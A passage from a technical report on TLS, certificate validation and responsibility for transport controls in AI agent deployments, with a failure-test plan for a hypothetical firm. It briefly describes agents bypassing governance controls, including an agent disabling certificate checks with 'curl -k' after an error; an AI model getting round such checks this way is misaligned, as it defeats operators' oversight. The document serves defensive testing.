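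Step 5 is unclear. The two sides agree on a TLS version during the handshake, and the specification doesn't define how the check would obtain that version. An implementation could open a test connection or merely compare two settings.

Microsoft's *agent-governance-mcp* (2026), the listing for version 3.2.2 of the toolkit's Rust package for MCP, supports this reading. Its dependencies include libraries for hashing, random numbers and text patterns, but none for TLS or HTTP, so the Rust package very probably does not inspect certificates itself. The Python package is separate and could differ.

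The specification doesn't cover pinning either. A server's entry has five fields: its name, its URL, the allowed authentication methods, whether it requires TLS, and the minimum version. None of these can hold a pin or a file of trusted CAs, so a team that needs either has to configure it in the HTTP client.

Following the six steps for two of Larkfield's connections shows what the check would catch:

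| Situation | Result of the steps as written |
|---|---|
| The orders server has an entry, and its URL is `http://orders.internal:8080/mcp` | Refused, because an entry requires TLS by default |
| The URL is the same, but the orders server has no entry | Probably allowed, because its bearer token is on the default list and the TLS requirement belongs to an entry |
| The orders server has an entry, but the calling code leaves out the URL | Probably allowed, because there is no `http://` to find |
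| The courier has an entry and an `https` URL, but an attacker answers with a home-made certificate | Allowed, because the check never sees the certificate |

An implementation could be stricter in the second and third cases. Elsewhere in the specification, Microsoft describes TLS 1.2 or later as the default requirement without limiting this to servers with entries. In the fourth case, an HTTP client with normal settings would still reject the certificate.

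The toolkit's trust-gated MCP client has its own address rules. It accepts `http` and `https` URLs, along with unencrypted and encrypted WebSocket URLs, and blocks `localhost` and `127.0.0.1` to stop attackers from tricking an agent into calling services on its own machine. On its own, this client would accept plain HTTP to another machine but refuse it on the local one, where it is least risky. The client's listed duties don't include consulting `McpAuthPolicy`, so a developer who uses both should confirm that something in the program calls the policy.

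### How far to trust the self-assessments

Microsoft's *Compliance* page describes all of the toolkit's standards mappings as internal self-assessments, not third-party certifications. The mappings are useful for finding features, but their coverage labels need checking.

Microsoft's undated *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* compares the toolkit with security controls from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. It claims that the toolkit fully covers encryption of sensitive data in transit, citing end-to-end message encryption and TLS enforcement in `McpAuthPolicy`.

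The toolkit encrypts messages with the Signal protocol, from the messaging app of the same name. This protects messages even from a proxy that terminates TLS. But both agents have to run the toolkit's AgentMesh component, and the model provider, the courier's tool server and the address service aren't agents. Of Larkfield's five connections, only connection 5 joins two agents, and the supplier would have to adopt AgentMesh too. For the other four, the claim of full coverage depends on a check of the URL.

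The same mapping lists secure network configuration as only partially covered and outside the toolkit's scope, and network traffic log collection as a gap. An auditor who read only the encryption row could easily conclude that the deployment needed no further work.

The mapping also marks encryption of data on end-user devices as fully covered, but the evidence is again message encryption, which protects data in transit. Its summary counts 28 fully covered safeguards, while the table underneath marks 35. The summary may be out of date, but its percentages are unreliable either way.

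Microsoft's NSA mapping credits the toolkit with "TLS validation", which many readers would take to mean certificate validation. The mapping is based on a review of the repository's documents and code modules and didn't examine a live deployment. As evidence of mTLS support, Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10* (April 2026) cites a .NET example that a developer would have to copy and adapt.

Two of the assessments from April 2026 disagree about whether credentials reach the audit log. The OWASP MCP mapping describes a component that removes passwords and tokens before logging. Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) reports that the log stores each tool call's parameters in full by default, including any credentials in them. Perhaps the two mappings describe different versions or settings. Either way, a team should make a call with a fake token and look for it in the log, because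 encrypting a token on the network achieves little if the log exposes it.

The LLM mapping, the most candid of the set, concludes that for six of ten risks, the toolkit contains modules that detect a problem but aren't connected to the code that blocks actions. Neither its table of unconnected modules nor the gateway specification's order of checks for a tool call includes `McpAuthPolicy`.

### When no policy is loaded

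Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, also undated, describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware and assigns network isolation to a separate infrastructure layer. It also warns that the toolkit allows every action if no policies are loaded. A developer could import the toolkit, forget the policy files and see a dashboard that labels the agent "governed" while the toolkit enforces no rules. However, if an error occurs during policy evaluation, the toolkit denies the action.

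The OWASP mapping from March, however, describes the policy engine as denying by default. The gateway specification states as a design principle that unknown agents start with no access to tools, but its list of allowed tools is empty by default, and an empty list allows every tool.

The operator can close this gap with strict mode, which denies every action that no rule allows. Microsoft also provides two commands, `agt doctor` and `agt audit`, for checking what the toolkit is enforcing. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists import-only use among several ways to run an agent without effective governance, and it credits the security firm Periculo with finding them. A tool registered under an unexpected name can also escape rules that refer to it by its usual name. The threat model's remaining risks include differences between the documented controls and what an organisation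 has deployed.

### Controls that need both sides

Some features of the toolkit work only if the deployment supplies something. One example is message signing, where the sender and receiver share a secret key $k$ and the sender attaches a signature to each message:

$$\text{signature} = \text{HMAC-SHA256}(k,\ \text{payload} \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{timestamp} \,\|\, \text{sender})$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining the fields, and the nonce is a value the sender uses only once. Someone without the key can't produce a matching signature for a changed message. The receiver rejects messages that are more than five minutes old or whose nonce it has already seen.

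By default, each receiver keeps its list of nonces in its own memory. Suppose Larkfield adopted signing for its orders server and ran two copies of it. An attacker who could read the traffic might record a signed refund request on its way to the first copy, then send it to the second within five minutes. The second copy wouldn't have the nonce on its list, so it would accept the request. The specification requires the toolkit to support a shared list, but the operator has to provide one. Signing also doesn't hide the message, so it can't replace TLS.

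The toolkit's vulnerability check has a similar weakness. It queries OSV, a public database, for known flaws in the packages behind an MCP server. Larkfield's egress rules would block this request because they don't allow connections to `api.osv.dev`. The specification then requires the toolkit to log an error and return an empty list. This is described in the specification as failing closed, but a program that blocks only servers with critical flaws would find none in the list and let every server through. The developers would see no vulnerabilities, while the blocked request would look to the platform team like the network rule working as intended.

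### The case for secure defaults in the toolkit

Developers mostly keep the default security settings, or get them wrong when they write their own, as happened in the payment SDKs and Emlog Pro. A safe default protects people who don't know about the problem.

Unlike the network, the toolkit also has the name of the host the agent meant to contact and can compare it with the certificate. An encrypted connection to an approved address looks the same to a firewall whether or not the client validated the certificate. And many agents run on developers' laptops, where there may be no platform team, service mesh or egress gateway.

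The main objection is that other code in the agent's process can override the toolkit's settings, while shell commands and subprocesses bypass them altogether.

Supporters of toolkit defaults can reply that this matters mainly when code is hostile. Most of the flaws documented in this report, including those in Emlog Pro, SageMaker, Nodemailer and Coder, came from developers' own settings, and a safe default that was hard to override would probably have prevented several of them. This reply is reasonable, but vulnerability databases can't show which problem is more common, because they record software flaws and would rarely record an agent that worked around a control.

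Defaults also help only if they are safe. A governance toolkit that allows everything until someone loads a policy has the same weakness it was meant to correct in other software.

### The case for enforcement in the deployment

In an article for developers, Microsoft argues that mature systems enforce boundaries around sensitive resources with central checks rather than relying on applications to behave well. Pomerium's *MCP Governance* makes a similar case, adding that client-side lists of allowed tools aren't enough and that a governance programme should produce evidence that its controls work. Pomerium has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the technical point holds because a network rule also applies to programs that bypass the toolkit.

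Central enforcement is also easier to change. Larkfield can update one egress policy in an afternoon, while agents may keep using old toolkit versions for months.

Network controls are poor at assessing TLS, which weakens this position. Only a gateway that decrypts the traffic can make up for a client that doesn't validate certificates. Deployments also have unsafe defaults, such as Istio's permissive mode.

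These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a toolkit's defaults cover settings nobody has thought about, and a deployment's rules still apply when code ignores a setting. An agent with shell access needs both. For a small agent that calls one model and can't run code, a toolkit that validates certificates provides most of the protection, though egress rules are still worth having.

Part of the toolkit can also count as part of the deployment. Microsoft's toolkit includes an MCP proxy, and all MCP traffic is supposed to go through it. If the proxy runs outside the agent's container and the network blocks every other route, the agent can't bypass it, and the proxy counts as part of the deployment. If the agent can still connect to tool servers directly, the proxy controls only the traffic that programs send through it.

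### OpenAI's division of responsibility

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide from August, assigns responsibility according to who runs each part. It uses the word "harness" for the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions. Three arrangements are common:

- A company runs the agent on its own infrastructure. It is responsible for the runtime, credentials and access controls, while the model provider runs the model and processes the data it receives.
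- A provider runs the agent platform. The provider then takes on more of the responsibility for infrastructure and for keeping customers' data separate. The company still decides who may use the agent, what the agent may access and when it needs approval.
- The two are mixed. A connector that the company runs inside its own network remains the company's responsibility, even if an agent on the provider's platform sends the requests.

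Larkfield has the first arrangement. It can't pass responsibility for its trust store or egress rules to the model provider, but it can expect the provider to protect API traffic after decrypting it.

OpenAI stresses that isolation depends on the environment where the harness runs, since a harness doesn't isolate an agent by itself. Its guide also advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For Larkfield, that means enforcing the £50 refund limit in the orders server, where it applies to every caller, even if the toolkit also checks it.

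The guide doesn't discuss TLS settings, and it mostly divides responsibility between the company and the provider. The toolkit's author is often a third party, who runs nothing but chose the HTTP client and its defaults. If Larkfield uses an SDK that skips certificate validation, the guide would hold Larkfield responsible, which is fair because Larkfield chose the SDK. But Larkfield's developers can fix the problem only if they know to check for it. OpenAI sells models and agent platforms, so it benefits when customers accept a large share of the responsibility.

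### A rule for assigning controls

For each control, it helps to ask three questions:

1. Who knows the right setting?
2. Who can enforce it, even against code that tries to ignore it?
3. Who would notice if it failed?

If one team knows the right setting, can enforce it, and would notice a failure, that team should own the control. More often, different teams meet these conditions. The team that knows the setting should then supply it, the team that can enforce it should apply it, and the team that would notice a failure should set up the alert or test. Writing down what each team must give the others is usually more useful than arguing over a single owner.

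**The host name check** belongs mainly to the toolkit. The agent's code knows which name it meant to reach, so the client is the natural place to compare that name with the certificate. Somebody has to test that the check runs, because without it a wrong name produces no error in the agent's log.

**Trust in an internal CA** has to be split between the platform team and the toolkit. The platform team knows which CA issues the company's certificates, and the toolkit has to accept that CA for one connection and reject others. If the CA file is missing, developers see a certificate error they can't properly fix themselves, so the platform team should supply the file and a contact for problems.

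**Limits on destinations** belong mainly to the deployment. The developers know which hosts the agent needs, but only the network can stop a program that bypasses the toolkit. Both the developers and the platform team need to see blocked connections, because a block may result from an attack or from a new feature the platform team wasn't told about.

The third question deserves the most attention because several TLS failures are silent. The agent still works normally over plain HTTP, with certificate validation disabled, or with a policy that is never used.

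The table applies the rule to ten controls. When a toolkit doesn't implement a control assigned to it, the developers using it have to add that control themselves or choose another toolkit.

| Control | Toolkit's duty | Deployment's duty | Gap if each assumes the other acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted addresses | Refuse plain HTTP except on the local machine | Give internal servers certificates and close port 80 | Tokens cross the network unencrypted |
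| Certificate validation | Check chain, dates and host name, with no option to skip | Keep variables and files that disable it out of images | The agent has an encrypted connection to an attacker |
| TLS version | Set a minimum for every client | Set a minimum on servers, ingress and proxies | Both ends accept an old version |
| Trusted CAs | Accept a CA file for each connection | Supply, protect and update the file | A certificate error leads someone to turn off validation |
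| Pins, if used | Check them after normal validation | Supply current and backup keys before each change | An old pin cuts off the agent |
| Programs outside the toolkit | Pass safe settings to subprocesses and scan generated code | Restrict destinations and isolate code | A script sends data anywhere, without validation |
| Client identity | Load the client certificate and its renewals | Issue certificates and list permitted callers | Any program that can reach the server can use it |
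| Decrypting proxies | Trust the inspection CA only where necessary | Validate the real server and protect the plain text | Nobody checks the real server's certificate |
| Dangerous tool calls | Require a loaded policy and ask for approval | Enforce limits in the service that acts | A forged call succeeds |
| Logs and revocation | Record failures without secrets | Store logs, send alerts and revoke stolen credentials | An attack goes unnoticed, or a stolen key keeps working |

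The last row includes revocation because repairing a connection doesn't invalidate credentials an attacker copied from it. OpenAI similarly distinguishes stopping an agent from revoking its credentials, because a token may remain valid after the agent has stopped. If Larkfield discovers that connection 1 ran without validation for a month, the developers can fix the client in minutes, but someone still has to replace the API key. The incident plan should name that person.

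### Who does what at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield has a development team, which writes the agent and chooses its toolkits, and a platform team, which runs the cluster. Their duties for the five connections could look like this:

| Connection | Development team | Platform team | Outside party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model provider | Validate certificates and confirm the address at startup | Allow the host through the gateway and store the API key | Protect data after decryption |
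| 2. Courier's MCP server | Refuse non-`https` addresses and review tool changes | Allow the server and its authorization server | Maintain certificates and OAuth settings |
| 3. Orders MCP server | Load the internal CA and move to `https` | Issue the certificate and restrict callers | None |
| 4. Address-checking API | Review the subprocess and its TLS settings | Restrict where the subprocess can connect | Maintain the API's certificate |
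| 5. Supplier's agent | Validate certificates and check the address in the Agent Card | Allow the supplier's gateway | Maintain the gateway and announce changes |

For **Connection 1**, the platform team should agree to tell the developers before changing the model's address, so they can update the agent's startup check to match. If Larkfield later adds its own model gateway, the platform team also becomes responsible for validating the provider's certificate.

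**On connection 2**, the courier controls the server but not how Larkfield connects to it. Larkfield can ask how much notice the courier gives before changing its tools, but the developers still have to review each change.

**Connection 3** is the easiest to misunderstand. The platform team might consider it finished once the mesh encrypts it, while the developers might see an `http` address and assume the mesh will always be there. If Larkfield used `McpAuthPolicy`, an entry for the orders server would reject that address. To keep the agent running, someone would have to set `require_tls` to false, and that setting could easily remain after the temporary exception ends.

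It is worth writing the exception down in a form both teams can check:

```yaml
connection: orders-mcp
exception: plain HTTP inside the encrypted mesh
allowed_because: the orders server has no certificate yet
supplies_certificate: platform team
changes_address_to_https: development team
watches_for_plain_text: platform team
ends: 2026-12-01
```

After the end date, the toolkit should refuse the `http` address again. That will stop order lookups if the certificate still isn't ready, so both teams have a reason to finish the work.

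**Connection 4** bypasses the agent's toolkit, and nobody at Larkfield wrote the local server that opens it. The developers installed the server's package, so they should be responsible for reviewing its code and updates. The platform team should be responsible for limiting where the server can connect. Those limits could be stricter than the agent's if the server's subprocess had its own pod.

**For connection 5**, Larkfield and its supplier should agree on the transport rules in writing, because A2A recommends certificate validation but does not require it. The agreement can specify the TLS version, whether both sides use client certificates, and who to call when one of those certificates is about to expire. If the supplier also adopted AgentMesh, AgentMesh's message encryption would protect requests beyond the supplier's gateway, but the two agents would first need a trustworthy way to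 exchange public keys.

Larkfield should review these duties when a different team takes over a connection or an agent gains a new tool. For example, if a package update opened a sixth connection, both teams would be following a table that doesn't cover it.

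## Testing that the controls work

A missing certificate check rarely causes an error, so an agent can run for months without a control that its configuration appears to include. To test the controls, Larkfield has to make its agent attempt connections that should fail and check that they do.

### Eight connections that should fail

The public site badssl.com has a separate host for each common TLS fault, and these hosts cover five of the eight tests below. Larkfield needs two small servers of its own for tests 1 and 7. One answers plain HTTP, and the other has a valid certificate but redirects every request to the first.

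| Test | Address | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain HTTP | `http://plain.larkfield.example` | Address refused, or no connection |
| 2. Expired certificate | `https://expired.badssl.com` | "Certificate has expired" |
| 3. Wrong host name | `https://wrong.host.badssl.com` | Host name mismatch |
| 4. Self-signed certificate | `https://self-signed.badssl.com` | "Self-signed certificate" |
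| 5. Unknown authority | `https://untrusted-root.badssl.com` | "Self-signed certificate in certificate chain" |
| 6. Obsolete TLS version | `https://tls-v1-1.badssl.com:1011` | Unsupported protocol version |
| 7. Redirect from HTTPS to HTTP | `https://redirect.larkfield.example` | Redirect refused, or no second connection |
| 8. Destination not allowed | `https://example.com` | No connection |

A test passes only if the connection fails for the expected reason, though the wording of the error varies between TLS libraries. For example, the test list for the TLS library of Tcl, a programming language, expects an expired-certificate error from `revoked.badssl.com`, so a client that ignored revocation would still appear to pass. For this reason, rustls' *badssl.rs*, a test file for a TLS library written in Rust, compares the full error message. It also includes a client with validation turned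 off, which must connect to the self-signed site. This confirms that the site is up and that its certificate causes the failure when validation is on. Larkfield can do the same with `curl -k`, and should also check that each client connects to a site with a valid certificate, such as `https://sha256.badssl.com`.

Larkfield's egress rules also cause false passes. In production they block badssl.com, so every test connection would fail at the gateway before the client received a bad certificate. The tests should therefore run in a staging copy of the deployment, with the same images and settings, where the gateway also allows the test hosts on ports 443, 1011 and 1012. Port 80 stays closed, and `example.com` stays off the allowlist.

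The maintainers of badssl.com intend it for manual testing and warn that it may change without notice. A private copy is safer for automated tests, and anyone can run one because the code is open source. The copy's certificates come from its own CA, which the staging clients have to trust, or they will reject even the site that should pass.

### Running the tests from three places

The toolkit's client has to run the tests inside the agent's process, after the agent has imported all its packages. An import can change the process's TLS defaults, as it did in the SageMaker SDK, and a separate script wouldn't detect the change.

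**The subprocess** is `curl`, started by the agent so that it inherits the same environment and home directory:

```
curl -sS -L --max-time 10 -o /dev/null -w "%{http_code}\n" \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer fake-test-token" \
  https://expired.badssl.com
```

The `-L` option makes `curl` follow redirects, which test 7 requires. An exit code of 60 means a certificate problem, 35 a failed handshake, 28 a timeout and 56 a connection that broke while `curl` was receiving data. A shell opened with `kubectl exec` won't have any variables the agent sets for itself while running, so using one isn't quite the same test.

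**The local tool server**, the Node.js program behind connection 4, normally calls only the address service. If the package has a setting for the service's address, Larkfield can point the server at each test host. Otherwise, the staging gateway can send traffic for `api.addresses.example` to a test server that presents each bad certificate in turn, much as Georgiev and colleagues did in 2012.

In that case, the expired and wrongly named certificates must come from a CA that the tool server trusts. *About Certificates*, in the documentation for the open-source intercepting proxy mitmproxy, gives an OpenSSL command for creating a CA. Larkfield can add this CA through `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` but must keep it out of the production image. For tests 1 and 8, a one-line Node.js script in the same pod is enough, because the network rules apply to the whole pod.

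### Expected results

All 24 checks should end in failure. Each cell names the control responsible:

| Test | Toolkit's client | Subprocess (`curl`) | Local tool server (Node.js) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain HTTP | Address check | Egress rules | Egress rules |
| 2. Expired certificate | Date check | `curl`'s default validation | Node's default validation |
| 3. Wrong host name | Host name check | `curl`'s default validation | Node's default validation |
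| 4. Self-signed certificate | Chain check | `curl`'s default validation | Node's default validation |
| 5. Unknown authority | Chain check | `curl`'s default validation | Node's default validation |
| 6. Obsolete TLS version | Minimum of TLS 1.2 | Minimum in `curl` or its TLS library | Node's default minimum |
| 7. Redirect to HTTP | Redirect rule | Egress rules, on the second request | Egress rules, on the second request |
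| 8. Destination not allowed | Egress rules | Egress rules | Egress rules |

The toolkit is responsible for seven of these results and the network for another seven. The other ten depend on the defaults of `curl` and Node.js, which a single flag or variable can override. If those defaults were overridden, nothing in Larkfield's deployment would stop the connections, so these ten tests are the most important to repeat.

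For tests 1 and 7, the plain HTTP server's log should contain no requests. If the fake token appears there, the client sent it unencrypted. Larkfield shouldn't use `http://orders.internal:8080` for test 1, because all three clients can reach it while the temporary exception lasts, and the mesh encrypts the traffic.

The client for connection 3 has stricter settings, so it needs two more checks. It requires TLS 1.3 and should therefore refuse `https://tls-v1-2.badssl.com:1012`. It trusts only Larkfield's internal CA, so it should also refuse the good site.

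### What a pattern of results means

If the toolkit's client refuses the expired certificate but the subprocess connects, the toolkit is working, and a stricter toolkit setting won't help. Something has turned off validation for `curl`, most likely an `insecure` line in `.curlrc` or a wrapper script that adds `-k`. Until someone removes it, any secret the agent sends with `curl` is at risk.

The same split on test 8 would be more serious. It would mean that an allowlist in the toolkit had blocked `example.com` and the network hadn't, so any script could send data anywhere.

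| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The toolkit connects in tests 2 to 5, but `curl` refuses | A dependency changed Python's defaults, or a developer supplied a client with `verify=False` |
| Only the tool server connects in tests 2 to 5 | Its package sets `rejectUnauthorized: false`, or its launch settings disable validation |
| A client connects only in test 3 | It validates the chain but not the host name |
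| All three connect in tests 2 to 5 | A decrypting proxy doesn't validate the servers it contacts |
| Everything fails, including the good site | The network blocked the tests, or the clients lack a CA they need |

A pass on test 5 shows only that the client rejects one unknown certificate authority (CA). It won't reveal an unwanted CA in the trust store, so somebody also has to compare the store with the list of CAs it should contain. The responsibility table shows who repairs each failure.

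### Testing a decrypting proxy

An organisation that decrypts its agents' traffic should run tests 2 to 6 again through the proxy. CISA's March 2017 alert, *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, sets a sensible minimum. If a client refuses a site in the certificate section of badssl.com when it connects directly, it should also refuse that site when it connects through the proxy.

CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, tried this with the Untangle firewall. By default, the firewall didn't inspect traffic to badssl.com, so the test would have measured only the browser's own checks. A tester should first request the good site with `curl -v` and confirm that the certificate's issuer is the inspection CA.

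Checks against a public test site can also miss connections between the parts of a proxy, which is where the Coder flaw was. To test such a connection, the operator has to put a bad certificate on the next staging server in the chain.

A proxy's correct refusal may look like a success to the agent, because the agent's TLS connection to the proxy is valid and the proxy may report the problem in an ordinary error page. The tester should check that the real server's log contains no request and that the toolkit treats the page as an error instead of giving it to the model as a tool result.

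The procedure is worth trying on a proxy whose behaviour is known. According to mitmproxy's *Options*, mitmproxy validates server certificates unless `ssl_insecure` is set to true. The test should pass with the default setting and fail with that option on. mitmproxy also has separate minimum TLS versions for client and server connections, so test 6 has to cover both.

### Testing mutual TLS

For connection 3, Larkfield can call the orders server from three pods:

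1. A pod outside the mesh has no client certificate, so `STRICT` mode should reject it.
2. A pod inside the mesh with a different service account has a valid certificate, so only the authorization policy can stop it.
3. The agent's pod should connect.

In Istio's version of the first check, `curl` reports status 000 and exits with code 56, while clients inside the mesh get status 200. Google Cloud's *Resolving security issues in Cloud Service Mesh* gives the matching message, "connection reset by peer". A timeout would suggest that a NetworkPolicy blocked the pod before the mesh could, in which case the test doesn't show whether mTLS is enforced. The second pod may get the same reset as the first, so the tester should check the ztunnel's log for the policy's refusal.

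Outside a mesh, the tester sends the request without a client certificate. Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* lists `CLAUDE_CODE_CLIENT_CERT` and `CLAUDE_CODE_CLIENT_KEY` as the variables that supply one to Claude Code. Clearing them in a terminal may not be enough, because they can also be set in `settings.json`.

A test that connects without a client certificate must wait for the server's reply, because in TLS 1.3 a client can finish its side of the handshake before the server rejects the missing certificate. Some servers complete the handshake and then refuse the request over HTTP. Tcl's list records a successful handshake with `client.badssl.com` without a client certificate. A second attempt, with a certificate from the wrong CA, checks that the server validates the certificates it receives.

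### Rehearsing a key change

Pins need a rehearsal before the first real key change. The site badssl.com has a host called `pinning-test`, but an ordinary client connects to it without trouble, so it can't test an agent's own pins. An operator can do so in staging, with a valid certificate for every key. Suppose the agents have pins for keys A and B:

1. The server uses key A, and the agents connect.
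2. The server switches to key B, and the agents still connect.
3. The server switches to key C, which isn't on the list, and every agent refuses.
4. The operator releases a new list with B and C, and measures how long the slowest agent takes to connect again.

Without step 3, a client that ignored its pins would pass. The time from step 4 has to be shorter than the notice the operator will get before a real change.

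Larkfield doesn't pin keys, but it can use the same rehearsal before it replaces its internal CA. The old and new CAs take the place of A and B, and an unrelated CA takes the place of C.

### Checking servers and source code

The eight tests examine clients. testssl.sh, a free command-line tool, examines servers. Once the orders server supports HTTPS, Larkfield can check it like this:

```
testssl.sh -p -S --add-ca /etc/larkfield/internal-ca.pem \
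  orders.internal:8443
```

The `-p` option shows which TLS versions the server accepts. The `-S` option shows the certificate's names, its chain and the days left before it expires. `--add-ca` adds Larkfield's CA to the authorities the tool trusts. The command has to run from the agent's pod because the orders server refuses other callers.

Revocation isn't among the eight tests because many clients don't check it. McPherrin (2026), in *The difficulty of making sure your website is broken*, explains that public CAs must host test sites with valid, expired and revoked certificates, and warns that even a browser may open the revoked one without an error. Let's Encrypt's program for its test sites keeps the revoked certificate unexpired, which avoids the false pass on badssl.com. DigiCert has similar sites for its roots. If Larkfield's agent connects to one of the revoked sites, Larkfield can't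 count on revocation to protect it from a stolen key.

Static analysis, which searches source code without running it, can find a disabled check in code that the tests never reach. Bandit's *B501* and Astral's *request-with-no-cert-validation (S501)* both flag `verify=False` in Python. CodeQL's *Request without certificate validation* does too, but CodeQL lists the rule only in its extended query suites, so teams should confirm that their scans include it. None of these rules targets the SageMaker override, which replaced a function instead of using `verify=False`.

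For Node.js, Semgrep's *problem-based-packs.insecure-transport.js-node.bypass-tls-verification.bypass-tls-verification* flags `rejectUnauthorized: false` and code that sets `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED` to 0. It scans only JavaScript and TypeScript, so it misses the variable in a container file. Fluid Attacks' *Json Yaml Tls Verification Disabled Env* covers the variable in templates for CloudFormation, an Amazon deployment service. Larkfield uses Kubernetes, so it would have to search its own deployment files for the variable.

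### Warning signs in operation

Certificate errors that suddenly stop deserve as much attention as the errors themselves. Suppose Larkfield's logs contain dozens of `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED` messages on Monday and none on Tuesday. Somebody may have installed the missing CA or added `verify=False`. If neither the server's certificate nor the client's CA file has changed, the second is more likely, and the change history should show a new flag or variable. An agent that can run commands could also disable verification within seconds, so it is worth searching its tool-call log for a certificate error followed by `curl -k`.

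Alerts have to cover the wording of each program's error messages. Instructions from DDEV, a tool for local web development, show that the same missing CA produces `SSL certificate problem` in `curl` and `SELF_SIGNED_CERT_IN_CHAIN` in npm.

Plain-text connections appear in flow logs, which record each connection's source, destination and port. In Larkfield's cluster, the logs for the agent's pods should show only DNS lookups and encrypted tunnels on port 15008. An attempt on port 80 or 8080 means some program tried plain HTTP outside the mesh, which is worth finding even if the network blocked it. Istio's migration guide shows how to confirm with `tcpdump` that the traffic is encrypted.

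Outages on renewal day are easier to diagnose by looking at who fails:

- If only pinned agents fail, the server probably has a new key.
- If only agents with a restricted trust store fail, the new certificate probably comes from a different CA.
- If most programs fail but browsers work, the server may have stopped sending an intermediate certificate, which some browsers can find for themselves.
- If every client fails at the moment the old certificate expires, the renewal failed or the server never loaded the new file.

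Each of these outages tempts someone to turn validation off. Once service is back, Larkfield should run tests 2 to 5 again.

### When to repeat the tests

Larkfield should automate the 24 checks and run them on every new agent image, including those that update the toolkit or a tool server's package. It should also run them after changes to the trust store, egress rules or a proxy. After the exception for the orders server ends on 1 December 2026, someone should confirm that the toolkit refuses the server's `http` address.

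A much smaller test can run each time a container starts. Anthropic includes one in its development container for Claude Code. The copy of the script on CodeFactor tries to reach `example.com` and stops with an error if the connection succeeds. It then tries GitHub's API and stops if that fails, which catches the case where the network is down.

This check covers only HTTPS. The same script allows outbound SSH to any address, so an agent could still send data to an unapproved server after the check passes. A start-up test should try every protocol the rules are supposed to block.

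### Evidence for a reviewer

A reviewer should ask the toolkit's maintainer for:

- the output of a recent test run against bad certificates, with the version tested and the exact errors
- the default settings for plain HTTP, redirects, trusted CAs and the minimum TLS version
- every option that weakens validation, and whether using it leaves a warning in the log
- the features that open connections outside the main client, such as update checks and OAuth code

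The reviewer should check that the tests are actually run, not just that a test file exists. In the rustls file, every test is marked `ignore`, so an ordinary test run skips them all. A maintainer who wrote their own code for building certificate chains should also have results from BetterTLS, which tests that code in more depth. Some of the results on its website are old, so the reviewer should ask for a new run.

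The operator should supply:

- dated results for all 24 checks, with error messages, server logs and the identifier of the image tested
- the results of the good-site checks, and the issuer of the certificate that each client received
- the mTLS results from all three pods, and any proxy or pin rehearsals
- the current exceptions, with an owner and an end date for each
- an example of an alert that reached a person, such as one from a deliberately expired certificate in staging

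If possible, the reviewer should pick two or three of the checks and watch the operator run them. Test 2 from the local tool server is a good choice, because it covers a program that neither the toolkit nor the network controls.
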